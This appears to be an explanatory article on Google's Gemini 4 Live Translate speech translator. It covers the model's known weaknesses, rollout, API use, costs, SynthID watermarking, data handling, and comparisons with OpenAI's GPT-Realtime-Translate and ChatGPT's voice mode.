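When the model is set to repeat speech that is already in the target language, background noise or music can introduce artefacts, such as stray sounds, into the repeated speech. Google recommends turning this setting off for one-way interpreting. With it off, listeners hear the original speaker directly.

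### Missing last words

Google's published limitations don't include a fault that one developer reported on Google's developer forum, under the title *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview consistently truncates the last words of translated audio output*. The developer found that the spoken translation stopped before its last few words, although the written transcript was often complete or nearly so. The model sent no signal that it had been interrupted.

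A missing ending is most dangerous when the rest of the sentence makes sense without it. If a pharmacist says "Take one tablet in the morning, but not with milk" and the translation omits the last four words, the customer hears what sounds like a complete instruction and has no reason to check the screen.

This is one developer's experience with a preview version, so it doesn't show how common the fault was or whether the model or the developer's software mainly caused it. However, the developer noticed that it strongly resembled known problems in Google's conversational audio models.

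### Which problems remain in Gemini 4 Live Translate?

Google has announced improvements in two of these areas. The table compares the 3.5 model's weaknesses with what Google has reported about the new model.

| Weakness in the 3.5 model | Reported change in Gemini 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|
| Misidentifies languages because of accents, similar languages or rapid switching | None |
| Voice shifts after long pauses | Google claims a more consistent voice but has published no figures |
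| Uses one voice for several speakers | None specific to groups |
| Lets some background noise through | None |
| Translates its own voice from a loudspeaker | Google claims improved echo handling |
| Cuts off the last words (one developer's report) | None |

TrustList's summary of the Gemini 4 Audio model card mentions the improved echo handling but no fix for language detection, groups of speakers or background noise. Both models build mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, and Google tends to publicise its improvements, so it is safest to assume the other weaknesses remain to some degree.

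### Hospitals, courts and emergency calls

GeekRadar's report on Google's test includes no separate error rate for medical, legal or emergency speech. By 5 December 2026, Gemini 4 Live Translate had been out for only three days, too short a time for a hospital or court to run a proper trial. Anyone deciding whether to use it in these settings therefore has to rely on general results and the earlier model's known failures, and neither is reassuring.

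The model's language list has gaps. A clinic that treats Afghan refugees, for example, could use it with patients who speak Dari, the Afghan form of Persian, if it handles their accent well enough, but not with patients who speak Pashto, which isn't on the list. Automatic detection might mistake Pashto for a supported language and produce a fluent but wrong translation, so staff should confirm the patient's language first.

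The other failures would also matter more than on a tour. A court record has to show who said what, so giving two witnesses the same voice could cause serious confusion. Emergency callers may be shouting while others talk in the background, and a dispatcher can't easily wait for quiet. At a medical appointment, relatives often answer for the patient or correct them.

A useful trial would have professional interpreters and the model translate the same realistic consultations. Bilingual clinicians, without knowing who or what produced each translation, would then count the errors that could harm a patient. The trial would need to be large, because finding no harmful errors in n independent sentences only shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/n. Each language pair would have 125 segments if Google's test were divided equally. Even with no harmful errors in those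 125, the true rate could be 2.4 per cent, or nearly five errors in a consultation of 200 segments. To show that the rate was below 0.1 per cent, a hospital would need about 3,000 sentences without a harmful error in every language pair it wanted to use.

Until such trials exist, a professional interpreter is the better choice for a diagnosis, a consent form or testimony. If none is available and the conversation can't wait, staff can reduce the risk by using short sentences, giving one instruction at a time and asking the patient to repeat each one back. If the patient repeats "one tablet in the morning" and leaves out the milk, the pharmacist knows to say that part again.

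## Where can people and developers use it, and what does it cost?

Anyone with an Android phone or an iPhone can use Gemini 4 Live Translate for free in the Google Translate app once the update reaches them. Google began releasing the model there on 2 December 2026 and opened it to developers and some Google Meet users the same day. Most business customers have to wait for access. The smart glasses go on sale on 10 December.

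| Product | Status in early December 2026 | Who can use the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate app | Gradual worldwide release from 2 December | Android and iPhone users |
| Google Meet | Gradual release from 2 December | Eligible Google AI subscribers first, Workspace customers later |
| Google AI Studio and the Gemini Live API | Release from 2 December | Developers |
| Google's business platform | Documentation covers the 3.5 model; new model expected later | Business customers, once it arrives |
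| Smart glasses | On sale in the United States from 10 December | People with US or South Korean accounts |

### The Translate app

Users can connect any headphones and tap "Live translate" or, on Android, hold the phone to their ear in listening mode.

Because the release is gradual, two people using the same feature on the same day may get different models. Paktechstan's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate* (2026), an article on a technology news site, says the new model covers 4,900 language pairs. This is probably not an expansion, because the figure seems to count each direction of translation separately.

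### Google Meet

In October, before the new model arrived, Google (2026) expanded Meet's translation to 63 languages and added automatic language detection. According to *Google Meet expands real-time translation across 63 languages* (Steele, 2026), a participant can open a translation control in the toolbar at any point in a call and pick the language they want to hear. Meet detects the language others are speaking and provides a translation as both audio and captions. This works in a web browser and on a phone.

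Each participant chooses a language separately, so a meeting is no longer limited to one language pair. Google had promised this in June with the 3.5 model, so that model probably powered the October version.

Google began moving Meet to Gemini 4 Live Translate in stages on 2 December and announced the change the next day, according to ケータイ Watch. It isn't clear whether Meet will go from 63 languages to the 70 or more that the model supports.

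The sources differ slightly on who gets the upgrade. Paktechstan lists eligible Google AI and Workspace subscribers together. McNeal reports that subscribers to Google AI, Google's paid consumer plans, have it now, while Workspace customers "will have to wait a little longer". TrustList gives the same order. People whose employers pay for Workspace will probably still have the older translator for now. Google AI subscribers may want to check their plan, since Google offered the original 2025 beta only to people on AI Pro and Ultra.

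### Smart glasses

Google developed the glasses with the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster. Paktechstan reports that the glasses go on sale in the United States on 10 December, and that live translation will work at launch in the United States and South Korea.

Kowalski (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Live Starts Rolling Out* that the glasses work only with accounts from those two countries. A French tourist who buys a pair in New York could not use them with her French account. An American could presumably use hers in Paris, but buyers may want to check whether Google also restricts the feature by location.

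Glasses let the wearer keep the phone in a pocket. If the sound comes from small speakers in the frame, the wearer can also hear the person talking clearly, which is harder with earphones that block the ear canal. But the microphones then sit close to the speakers, so glasses depend more than headphones do on the echo reduction that Google says it has improved.

### Google AI Studio and the business platform

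Google AI Studio is a website where developers can try Google's models before writing any software. Google's guide for the 3.5 translator links to a page there where a developer can speak into a microphone and hear the translation. The guide also offers an example app to copy and instructions for coding agents, which are AI tools that write software. To build translation into a product, developers use the Gemini Live API.

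Larger companies often prefer Agent Platform, part of Google Cloud, because it lets them manage AI models alongside their other cloud services. Google documents the 3.5 translator there and provides a notebook of sample code. TrustList's summary of the model card for the new generation includes "Gemini for business" among the places where the new translator is available, but McNeal says those customers have to wait too. The card may list every planned outlet.

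AI Founders' *Gemini 4 Live stojí třetinu ceny OpenAI* (2026), a Czech commentary, notes that Gemini 4 Live, the conversational model, is still a preview and has no business contract terms yet. Such terms usually cover things like reliability and what happens when the service fails. The commentary isn't about the translator, but Google released both on the same day through the same API, so a hotel chain has reason to check the translator's terms before relying on it at reception desks.

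### A developer session, step by step

The steps below come from Google's documentation for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. The new model uses the same API, so most of the steps should still apply, but developers will need the new model's name.

1. The app opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and lets both sides send messages at any time. An ordinary web request sends something complete and waits for a complete answer, which would suit a turn-based translator better. In Google's example, the address includes an API key, a secret code that identifies the developer's account.
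2. The app sends a setup message. This gives the model's name, `gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview`, asks for audio in return, and turns on transcripts of the original and the translation. It also sets the target language with a standard code, such as "hi" for Hindi or "pt-BR" for Brazilian Portuguese.
3. The app records the speaker and sends the sound in small chunks, without waiting for the end of a sentence.
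4. Translated audio comes back in chunks over the same connection, along with pieces of the two transcripts. The app puts the audio in a queue and plays it in order.
5. When the tour ends, the app closes the connection. It also needs code to deal with errors and with a connection that closes unexpectedly.

The Live API has generally used uncompressed 16-bit audio, at 16,000 samples a second for input and 24,000 for output. If the translator uses the same formats, one second of the guide's voice takes up 32,000 bytes, and a chunk of a tenth of a second takes up 3,200. The app has to fill a chunk before sending it, so smaller chunks reduce the delay. With one-second chunks, the model would receive the guide's first word up to a second late, which would cancel most of the 1.37 seconds that Google saved.

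An hour of audio in these formats uses about 115 megabytes sent and 173 received, and the API's text encoding adds another third. That is a lot for a tourist on an expensive roaming plan. A developer can reduce it by sending compressed audio between the phone and their own server, which then connects to Google. Using a server also keeps the API key off the phone, where a thief could extract it and run up charges on the developer's account.

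#### Speech already in the target language

When speech is already in the target language, the 3.5 model stays silent by default, but a developer can have it repeat the speech instead. The better choice depends on what the listener can hear. On the boat, everyone nearby can hear a Hindi speaker ask a question, so repeating it would only get in the way. A radio station that broadcasts only the Hindi output would have a gap whenever a guest switched to Hindi, so it might prefer the repetition despite the risk of added noise.

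#### Long sessions

A long lecture could exceed the token limits. Google has said that earlier Live API models use about 25 tokens per second of audio. At that rate, the input limit of about 131,000 tokens covers about 87 minutes of speech, and the output limit of about 65,500 covers about 44 minutes of translation.

An output limit may apply to one response or to a whole session, and a simultaneous translator has no obvious point at which one response ends. Before using the model for a two-hour lecture, a developer should test it for two hours. If the app must open a new session, it should do so during a pause, because it could otherwise lose part of a sentence. The new session would also start without the names and topics from the previous one.

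#### What the API doesn't support

Google lists ten features that the 3.5 translator lacks: function calling, code execution, search, extended reasoning, Google Maps, searching uploaded files, reading web pages, generating images, producing structured data and caching material for reuse.

Because the model lacks function calling, it can't trigger actions in an app, such as showing a map when the driver mentions gate four. It also lacks structured output, so it can't turn a conversation at a hotel desk into a completed booking form. A developer can pass the transcript to a second, general model for either task, but this adds delay and a second charge.

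The 3.5 model accepts only audio input, which may be more of a nuisance. A tour company could give a human interpreter a list of the buildings and architects on its route to study the night before, but there is apparently no way to give the model that list in writing.

### What an hour of translation costs

TrustList reports that Google's model card for the new generation doesn't list a price. The price of the 3.5 model is the best available guide to what developers will pay. Opper, which sells access to many AI models through one connection, charges $3.50 per million input tokens and $21 per million output tokens for it, though this could include a markup on Google's prices.

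The table gives the cost of one hour of continuous speech. At an assumed 25 tokens a second, each direction uses 90,000 tokens (3,600 seconds × 25).

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 90,000 | $3.50 | $0.32 |
| Translated speech | 90,000 | $21.00 | $1.89 |
| **Total** | **180,000** | | **$2.21** |

This is about 3.7 cents a minute, six-sevenths of it for the translated voice. The total rises in proportion to the token rate, so the hour would cost $2.82 at 32 tokens a second, the rate Google has used for recordings sent to its ordinary Gemini API. The calculation assumes that Google counts each second of sound only once. Transcripts could add a little if Google charges for them separately.

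Pauses in speech may not save much money. If the new translator outputs silence while it waits, as Google's 2025 model did, and Google counts that silence as output, a minute with long pauses costs the same as a minute of continuous speech.

An hour of two-way conversation costs more because it takes two copies of the translator, one for each direction. Both copies process audio for the whole hour, which doubles the input cost to $0.63. If Google charges only for spoken output, the two copies together produce about an hour of speech, and the total is $2.52. If it also charges for silence, the output cost doubles and the total is $4.41.

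A tour company's cost depends much more on the number of languages than on the number of passengers. Translating a forty-minute tour into Hindi would cost about $1.47, whether the company sends the audio to one pair of headphones or fifty. Five languages would cost about $7.35. Passengers could instead use the Translate app at no cost to the company, but each phone would have to pick up the guide's voice from its owner's seat, so a clean signal from the guide's microphone may be worth a few dollars.

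If all 10 million of Grab's monthly calls between travellers and drivers lasted a minute and needed translation both ways, translating them would cost about $420,000 a month at the lower two-way rate. Most of those calls probably don't need translation, so Grab could save money if its app used language detection to start the translator only when necessary.

AI Founders and Paktechstan report a price of about $0.023 a minute, or $1.38 an hour, for Gemini 4 Live. That is the conversational model, so the figure shouldn't be used to budget for translation. Paktechstan also reports that Google kept that model's price the same as its predecessor's. If Google did the same for the translator, the estimate of $2.21 an hour still holds.

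### The SynthID watermark

Gemini 4 Live Translate's output should carry a SynthID watermark, as the 3.5 model's did, because Google wrote in June that it watermarks "all audio generated by our models".

When Google DeepMind introduced the audio version in 2023, it said the program turns the sound into a spectrogram (a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment), adds a faint pattern to the picture, and turns the result back into sound. Google DeepMind designed the pattern to survive common changes such as added noise, MP3 compression and speed changes.

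A watermark is useful because the translator imitates real people's voices. Suppose a clip spreads online in which the Chicago guide, who speaks no Hindi, seems to insult the city in fluent Hindi. If a detector finds the watermark, she can show that a Google model produced the voice.

However, she can't show from the watermark alone that she never made the insult. She may have said it in English and been translated correctly, the translator may have made a mistake, or someone may have made the clip without her. McNeal reports that Gemini 4 Live lets developers replicate a voice, and its audio should have the watermark too. A detector that reports only whether SynthID is present would give the same result for a genuine translation and for a script read in a copy of her voice. She would need a recording of what she said in English to settle the matter.

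The watermark can't help much during a conversation either. People on the phone don't hear it, so an app still has to tell them they are listening to a machine. This matters more as the imitation improves, because if a driver's translated voice sounds just like him, a traveller may think a mistranslation is what he meant to say.

A missing watermark doesn't prove that a recording is genuine. Another company's model could have produced the recording, or heavy editing could have damaged the watermark. When the translated voice plays over the original, as it does in Meet, a recording contains both, so a watermark in the file doesn't mean that every voice in it is artificial.

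### What happens to the audio

The rules on storing and using speech depend on the product. For developers, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* refers to the Gemini API Additional Terms of Service. In 2025, those terms had very different rules for free and paid use.

When people used the model for free, including in AI Studio, Google could use their inputs and the model's outputs to improve its products, and human reviewers could examine some of this data. In its terms, Google told users not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information. Google said it didn't use data from paid use to improve its products, but kept it for a limited time to detect abuse. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the paid rules on data use also applied to free users.

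A clinic in Chicago that wants to try the translator with a free AI Studio account should therefore have two staff members act out an appointment rather than test it on a real consultation. Before using it with patients, the clinic would need to get a paid account and check the current terms against medical privacy law.

A company that buys access through a reseller should read both the reseller's rules and Google's, and check where the audio goes. Opper lists only one route for the 3.5 translator, in the United States, which could rule it out for a company that has promised to keep customers' calls in Europe.

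Google has long promised not to train its generative models on Workspace customers' content without permission. Google AI subscribers who use Meet with a personal account don't have a Workspace contract, so Google's consumer privacy policy and their account settings apply instead, as they do in the Translate app. Two people in the same Meet call can therefore have different protections if one uses a Workspace account and the other uses a personal one.

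The people around the user haven't accepted any terms. During continuous listening, a phone at a market sends Google the voices of traders and other shoppers, most of whom don't know that a translator is on. Even if Google deleted every recording immediately, the user would still have a transcript of what those people said. Laws in some places require everyone's consent to record a conversation, so in a private conversation it is safer and more polite to ask first.

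## How does it compare with OpenAI's translation products?

OpenAI's closest equivalent to Gemini 4 Live Translate is GPT-Realtime-Translate, a simultaneous speech translator that accepts more than 70 languages but outputs only 13. OpenAI sells it to developers to build into their own apps. People who want an interpreter on their phone can use ChatGPT's voice mode, which runs on a different model, GPT-Live. No independent test seems to have compared Gemini 4 Live Translate with either OpenAI model, but two companies have tested GPT-Realtime-Translate against Google's 3.5 model.

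### GPT-Realtime-Translate

OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-Translate on 7 May 2026, about a month before Google released Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. The two work in much the same way. The developer's app streams sound to the model and specifies only the target language. OpenAI has a separate endpoint (a web address) for translation and returns the translated speech in chunks a fifth of a second long.

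OpenAI trained gpt-realtime-translate on "thousands of hours of professional interpreter audio", according to its developer guide, *Build Live Translation Apps with gpt-realtime-translate* (2026). OpenAI credits this training with helping the model to translate speech without replying to it, and to wait for enough context before speaking. Recordings of interpreters show when a skilled person chose to wait, whereas Google trained Meet's original translator on computer-made translations and had to estimate the right timing for them.

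But interpreters leave things out and use more general wording to cope with the load on their memory, as Ding (2026) describes in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*. OpenAI's model may have learned to do the same. Listeners might welcome this, but an automatic grader could count some of the omissions as errors.

The launch post, OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), gives no delay or quality scores of OpenAI's own for the translator. Its only test result comes from a customer, BolnaAI, which builds voice software for India. BolnaAI reported that the model's word error rate in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu was 12.5 per cent lower than that of any other model it tested. Word error rate normally measures transcription:

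word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

If the next-best model made 16 errors per 100 words, a 12.5 per cent reduction would bring that down to 14. The result suggests that the model recognises speech in Indian languages well, but a system can recognise every word and still translate the sentence badly. BolnaAI didn't name the other models, and Google's 3.5 translator wasn't yet on sale. Oddly, OpenAI's published list of input languages includes Hindi and Telugu but not Tamil.

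According to OpenAI's guide, the model sometimes substitutes the wrong name, and developers can't give it a glossary or pronunciation guide. On the Chicago boat, a tour company would have to test the name of each building and architect. The model also tends to stay silent when someone is already speaking the target language, so a mixture of Spanish and English translated into English can sound choppy. OpenAI advises developers to lower the volume of the original speech instead of muting it, so the listener still hears the English parts.

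OpenAI's translated voice follows the speaker's tone, pitch and style, and changes when someone else starts talking. Developers can't choose a different voice, but Google offers more than 2,000 preset ones.

GPT-Realtime-Translate costs $0.034 a minute, or $2.04 an hour, close to the estimated $2.21 an hour for Google's 3.5 model. OpenAI's price is easier to predict because OpenAI charges by audio length rather than by token. A forty-minute tour in Hindi would cost $1.36, about eleven cents less than with Google. But a transcript of the original speech requires a second OpenAI model at $0.017 a minute, which raises the total to $3.06 an hour. A two-way conversation needs two sessions and costs $4.08 an hour without those transcripts, compared with an estimated $2.52 to $4.41 for Google's model.

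It is less clear how much speech OpenAI's model can take into account. OpenAI's product page, *gpt-realtime-translate*, lists a context window of 16,000 tokens, an eighth of the figure for Gemini 4 Live Translate. Microsoft's page for the same model on its cloud service, also titled *gpt-realtime-translate*, lists 128,000. The two companies may have set different limits, or one page may be wrong. The size of the context window matters most for long lectures.

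### ChatGPT as an interpreter

ChatGPT's voice mode used to wait until the user had finished speaking, so it could only translate turn by turn (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 8 July 2026, OpenAI replaced the underlying models with GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini. Both are full-duplex, so they can listen and speak at the same time. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new GPT-Live lets ChatGPT listen and speak at the same time* reports that OpenAI released them to all ChatGPT users, including free users, and lists live translation among the features.

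OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to developers on 10 September, according to its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. It released an update, GPT-Live-1.1, to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October. The Chinese news report *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (凤凰网, 2026) says the update recognises letters and numbers more reliably, which should help when a driver reads out a gate number or a licence plate. OpenAI opened the update to developers on 19 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (自由時報, 2026). GPT-Realtime-Translate is probably still OpenAI's latest dedicated translator, as the company doesn't appear to have released a newer one by early December.

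In its May guide, OpenAI gave two reasons not to use a general voice model as an interpreter. Such models worked in turns, and they sometimes answered a question or followed an instruction instead of translating it. GPT-Live's full-duplex design deals with the first problem, but not necessarily the second. Even when told to interpret, ChatGPT might look up a boat timetable instead of translating a passenger's question about it. A dedicated translator should be less likely to make this mistake.

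GPT-Live can also say "mhmm" or "got it" while someone is talking. That makes a conversation with an assistant feel natural, but a person listening to a translation might think the other speaker had agreed to something.

A conversational model, however, can do things that a translator can't. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* explains that GPT-Live passes harder questions to a reasoning model, GPT-5.5, which works in the background while the voice model keeps talking. If a German colleague says a problem "is not my beer", the user can ask ChatGPT what that means. She can also tell it in advance that the meeting is about bridge design, or ask it to use polite forms. For a dinner with friends, this flexibility may be worth an occasional unwanted answer. A dedicated translator makes more sense for a lecture, where nobody wants to talk to the interpreter.

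### The two companies side by side

The table compares the dedicated translators and adds ChatGPT under consumer access. The blank cells are for figures that OpenAI didn't publish at launch.

| | Google: Gemini 4 Live Translate | OpenAI: GPT-Realtime-Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Languages in | More than 70 | More than 70 |
| Languages out | More than 70 | 13 |
| Delay in the company's own test | 1.83 seconds to the first sound; 4.81 seconds for the average word | |
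| Quality in the company's own test | 0.64 on a scale of 0 to 1 | |
| Voice | Resembles the speaker's; preset voices for developers | Follows the speaker's; no choice of voice |
| Price for developers | Not on the model card; about $2.21 an hour for the 3.5 model | $2.04 an hour |
| Consumer access | Google Translate app, free; Google Meet for eligible subscribers | Other companies' apps; ChatGPT translates with GPT-Live, on free and paid plans |
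| Developer access | Gemini Live API, Google AI Studio | OpenAI's Realtime API, Microsoft Foundry |

Businesses may also care where their data is handled. OpenAI says its Realtime API fully supports keeping data in the European Union, and Microsoft runs the translator in France, Canada and India.

### Google's claim to lead its rivals

Google says its new model also compares well with other companies' translators. McNeal reports Google's claim that the model has the fastest start time on the "Pareto frontier" (the best available trade-offs between quality and latency). Google bases this claim on its own evaluation and on the wait for the first sound. GeekRadar's account of the evaluation gives figures only for Google's two models, so it doesn't show how far ahead of OpenAI the new one might be.

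The choice of delay measure could change the result. A hypothetical rival might start after 2.5 seconds, score 0.62 for quality and deliver the average word 3.6 seconds late. By start time, Gemini 4 Live Translate would be faster and more accurate. By average delay, the rival would be more than a second faster and only slightly less accurate, so both systems would be on the frontier. A lecture audience might well prefer the rival for its shorter average delay.

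### Tests by other companies

The more detailed of the two outside tests is in *Babelfish*, a paper by Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) from the earbud maker Timekettle and Xinjiang University. They sent English and Chinese recordings to several commercial translators between 30 October and 1 November 2026, a month before Gemini 4 Live Translate came out. They measured quality mainly with COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with the original and with a human translation, scored here from 0 to 100. They measured delay as how far the translated text ran behind the speaker on average.

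| Material | COMET, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | COMET, GPT-Realtime-Translate | Delay, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Delay, GPT-Realtime-Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, scientific talks | 83.1 | 84.1 | 1.98 seconds | 4.50 seconds |
| English to Chinese, long spontaneous speech | 76.3 | 77.5 | 2.24 seconds | 4.86 seconds |
| English to Chinese, sentences read aloud | 84.0 | 83.0 | 2.53 seconds | 3.55 seconds |
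| Chinese to English, long spontaneous speech | 72.2 | 74.5 | 2.06 seconds | 4.15 seconds |
| Chinese to English, sentences read aloud | 80.4 | 79.6 | 2.82 seconds | 3.56 seconds |

Google's 3.5 model was faster than OpenAI's on all eleven sets of recordings in the study, with an average delay of about 2.6 seconds compared with 3.6. The gap was widest on long recordings. When Deng and colleagues cut the spontaneous English speech into single sentences, OpenAI's delay fell from 4.86 to 2.92 seconds, while Google's rose from 2.24 to 2.74. OpenAI's model may therefore fall further behind when a speaker keeps talking, although the researchers also had to calculate the delay slightly differently for long recordings.

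The quality results are much closer, and they depend on the measure. By COMET, OpenAI's model was slightly better on the talks and spontaneous speech in the table, and Google's was slightly better on the sentences read aloud. OpenAI's model led on seven of the eleven sets by CometKiwi, a version of COMET that doesn't need a human translation. Google's led on ten by BLEU, but OpenAI's Chinese text contained English punctuation, which may have lowered its score. Deng and colleagues cite earlier research in which neural measures like COMET matched human judgments more closely, but they say people would need to check the translations to settle the disagreement.

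These results cover only text, so they leave out faults in the voice and any extra delay in speaking. The researchers also sent their requests from mainland China through proxies (intermediate servers), which probably added to both companies' delays. OpenAI's translator returned valid results for only part of one large collection of short recordings, so the researchers estimated its quality scores for the rest.

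Gradium, a company that sells speech models, ran the other test, using conversations in English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese. The average delay was 2.9 seconds for Google's 3.5 model and 3.6 seconds for OpenAI's, about the same gap as in Deng and colleagues' study. Gradium also scored the translations with MetricX, Google's automatic grader. Its own model scored better than Google's and about the same as OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI translated these conversations more accurately than Google. But Gradium used private recordings, so nobody else can repeat the test, and it didn't say how it defined delay.

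Both companies were promoting their own translators, and each found that its own did best overall. They had less reason to favour Google over OpenAI or the reverse, so their results comparing those two are more believable.

Google's speed advantage may have shrunk since then. In Google's test, the average delay rose by 0.81 seconds from the 3.5 model to the Gemini 4 model. If the same increase applied to Deng and colleagues' recordings, Gemini 4 Live Translate would average about 3.4 seconds, against 3.6 for OpenAI. In Gradium's test, it would average 3.7 seconds, slightly slower than OpenAI's model. These estimates are rough because the tests measure delay differently. The new model's translations have probably improved, but the rise in Google's score from 0.54 to 0.64 can't be converted into points on COMET or MetricX.

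### Why results from different tests don't line up

The same translator can have very different delays in different tests. Deng and colleagues measured 2.1 seconds for Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, a commercial translator from China, on a set of English talks translated into Chinese. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) reports 5.3 seconds for the same system on the same talks. The results probably differ mainly because Deng and colleagues timed the text, while the other study timed the spoken translation. In the second study, the delay rose to 9.4 seconds for translation into Japanese.

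The difference between Google's 4.81 seconds for Gemini 4 Live Translate and the 3.6 seconds for GPT-Realtime-Translate doesn't show that OpenAI's model is faster, because Google timed spoken words in 12 language pairs, while Deng and colleagues timed text in one. Comparisons are much safer within a single test, where both systems get the same recordings.

Results also depend on the kind of speech. Ding compared five machine interpreters, including those in Microsoft Teams and Tencent Meeting, with 26 human interpreters working from English into Chinese. Expert raters graded each version on meaning. The best machine matched some of the strongest humans on a prepared speech by the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, but no machine came close to them on an unrehearsed interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A test that uses only sentences read aloud could therefore overstate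 how well any translator would do in an ordinary meeting.

Ding left out Google's and OpenAI's developer interfaces because the study covered only finished products that the public could use. Researchers could use the same method to compare the two by having both interpret the same prepared talks and unrehearsed conversations over the same connection. They would also need to grade the speech itself and record when each translated sentence ends.

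### When the output language decides

Because prices and measured quality are so close, the choice between Google and OpenAI may depend on which languages a customer needs. OpenAI's 13 output languages are Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. They include six of the European Union's 24 official languages, compared with 22 on Google's list for the 3.5 model. OpenAI's list also lacks Arabic, Bengali, Dutch, Polish, Thai and Turkish.

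OpenAI lists 74 input languages and 13 output languages. Pairing different languages gives 949 translation combinations, compared with 5,700 from Google's list for the 3.5 model. The difference is proportionally larger for conversations, because both people's languages must be available as outputs. OpenAI's 13 output languages form 78 pairs, and Google's 76 form 2,850.

If a company holds a call between Chicago, Madrid and Warsaw, and everyone wants to speak and hear their own language, the call requires six translation tasks.

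| From | Into | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | English | Yes | Yes |
| Polish | English | Yes | Yes |
| Polish | Spanish | Yes | Yes |
| English | Polish | No | Yes |
| Spanish | Polish | No | Yes |

With GPT-Realtime-Translate, staff in the Warsaw office can speak Polish and be understood by the others, but they have to listen in English or another of the 13 output languages. Staff who could comfortably follow an hour of English might not need a translator. The company could produce Polish by feeding OpenAI's English transcript into a separate text translator and speech synthesiser, but this cascade would add delay and more chances for mistakes.

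Price is unlikely to change the decision, because either service would cost little compared with an hour of several employees' time. OpenAI recommends a separate session for each speaker and target language, so its four tasks would cost $8.16 an hour. At the estimated price of Google's 3.5 model, all six tasks would cost $5.67 an hour if Google charges only for spoken output and $13.23 if it also charges for silence.

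If the third office were in Milan instead of Warsaw, Google's and OpenAI's translators could both handle the whole call, because Italian is one of OpenAI's 13 languages. The company could then try each on a call and choose the one its staff found easier to follow.

Language coverage can also favour OpenAI. Its input list includes Bosnian, Haitian Creole, Kurdish, Welsh and Yoruba, none of which is on Google's list for the 3.5 model. A museum in Cardiff translating a Welsh lecture into English would have reason to try OpenAI's translator first. It would need a human interpreter or another product to translate an English lecture into Welsh, because neither company lists Welsh as an output language.
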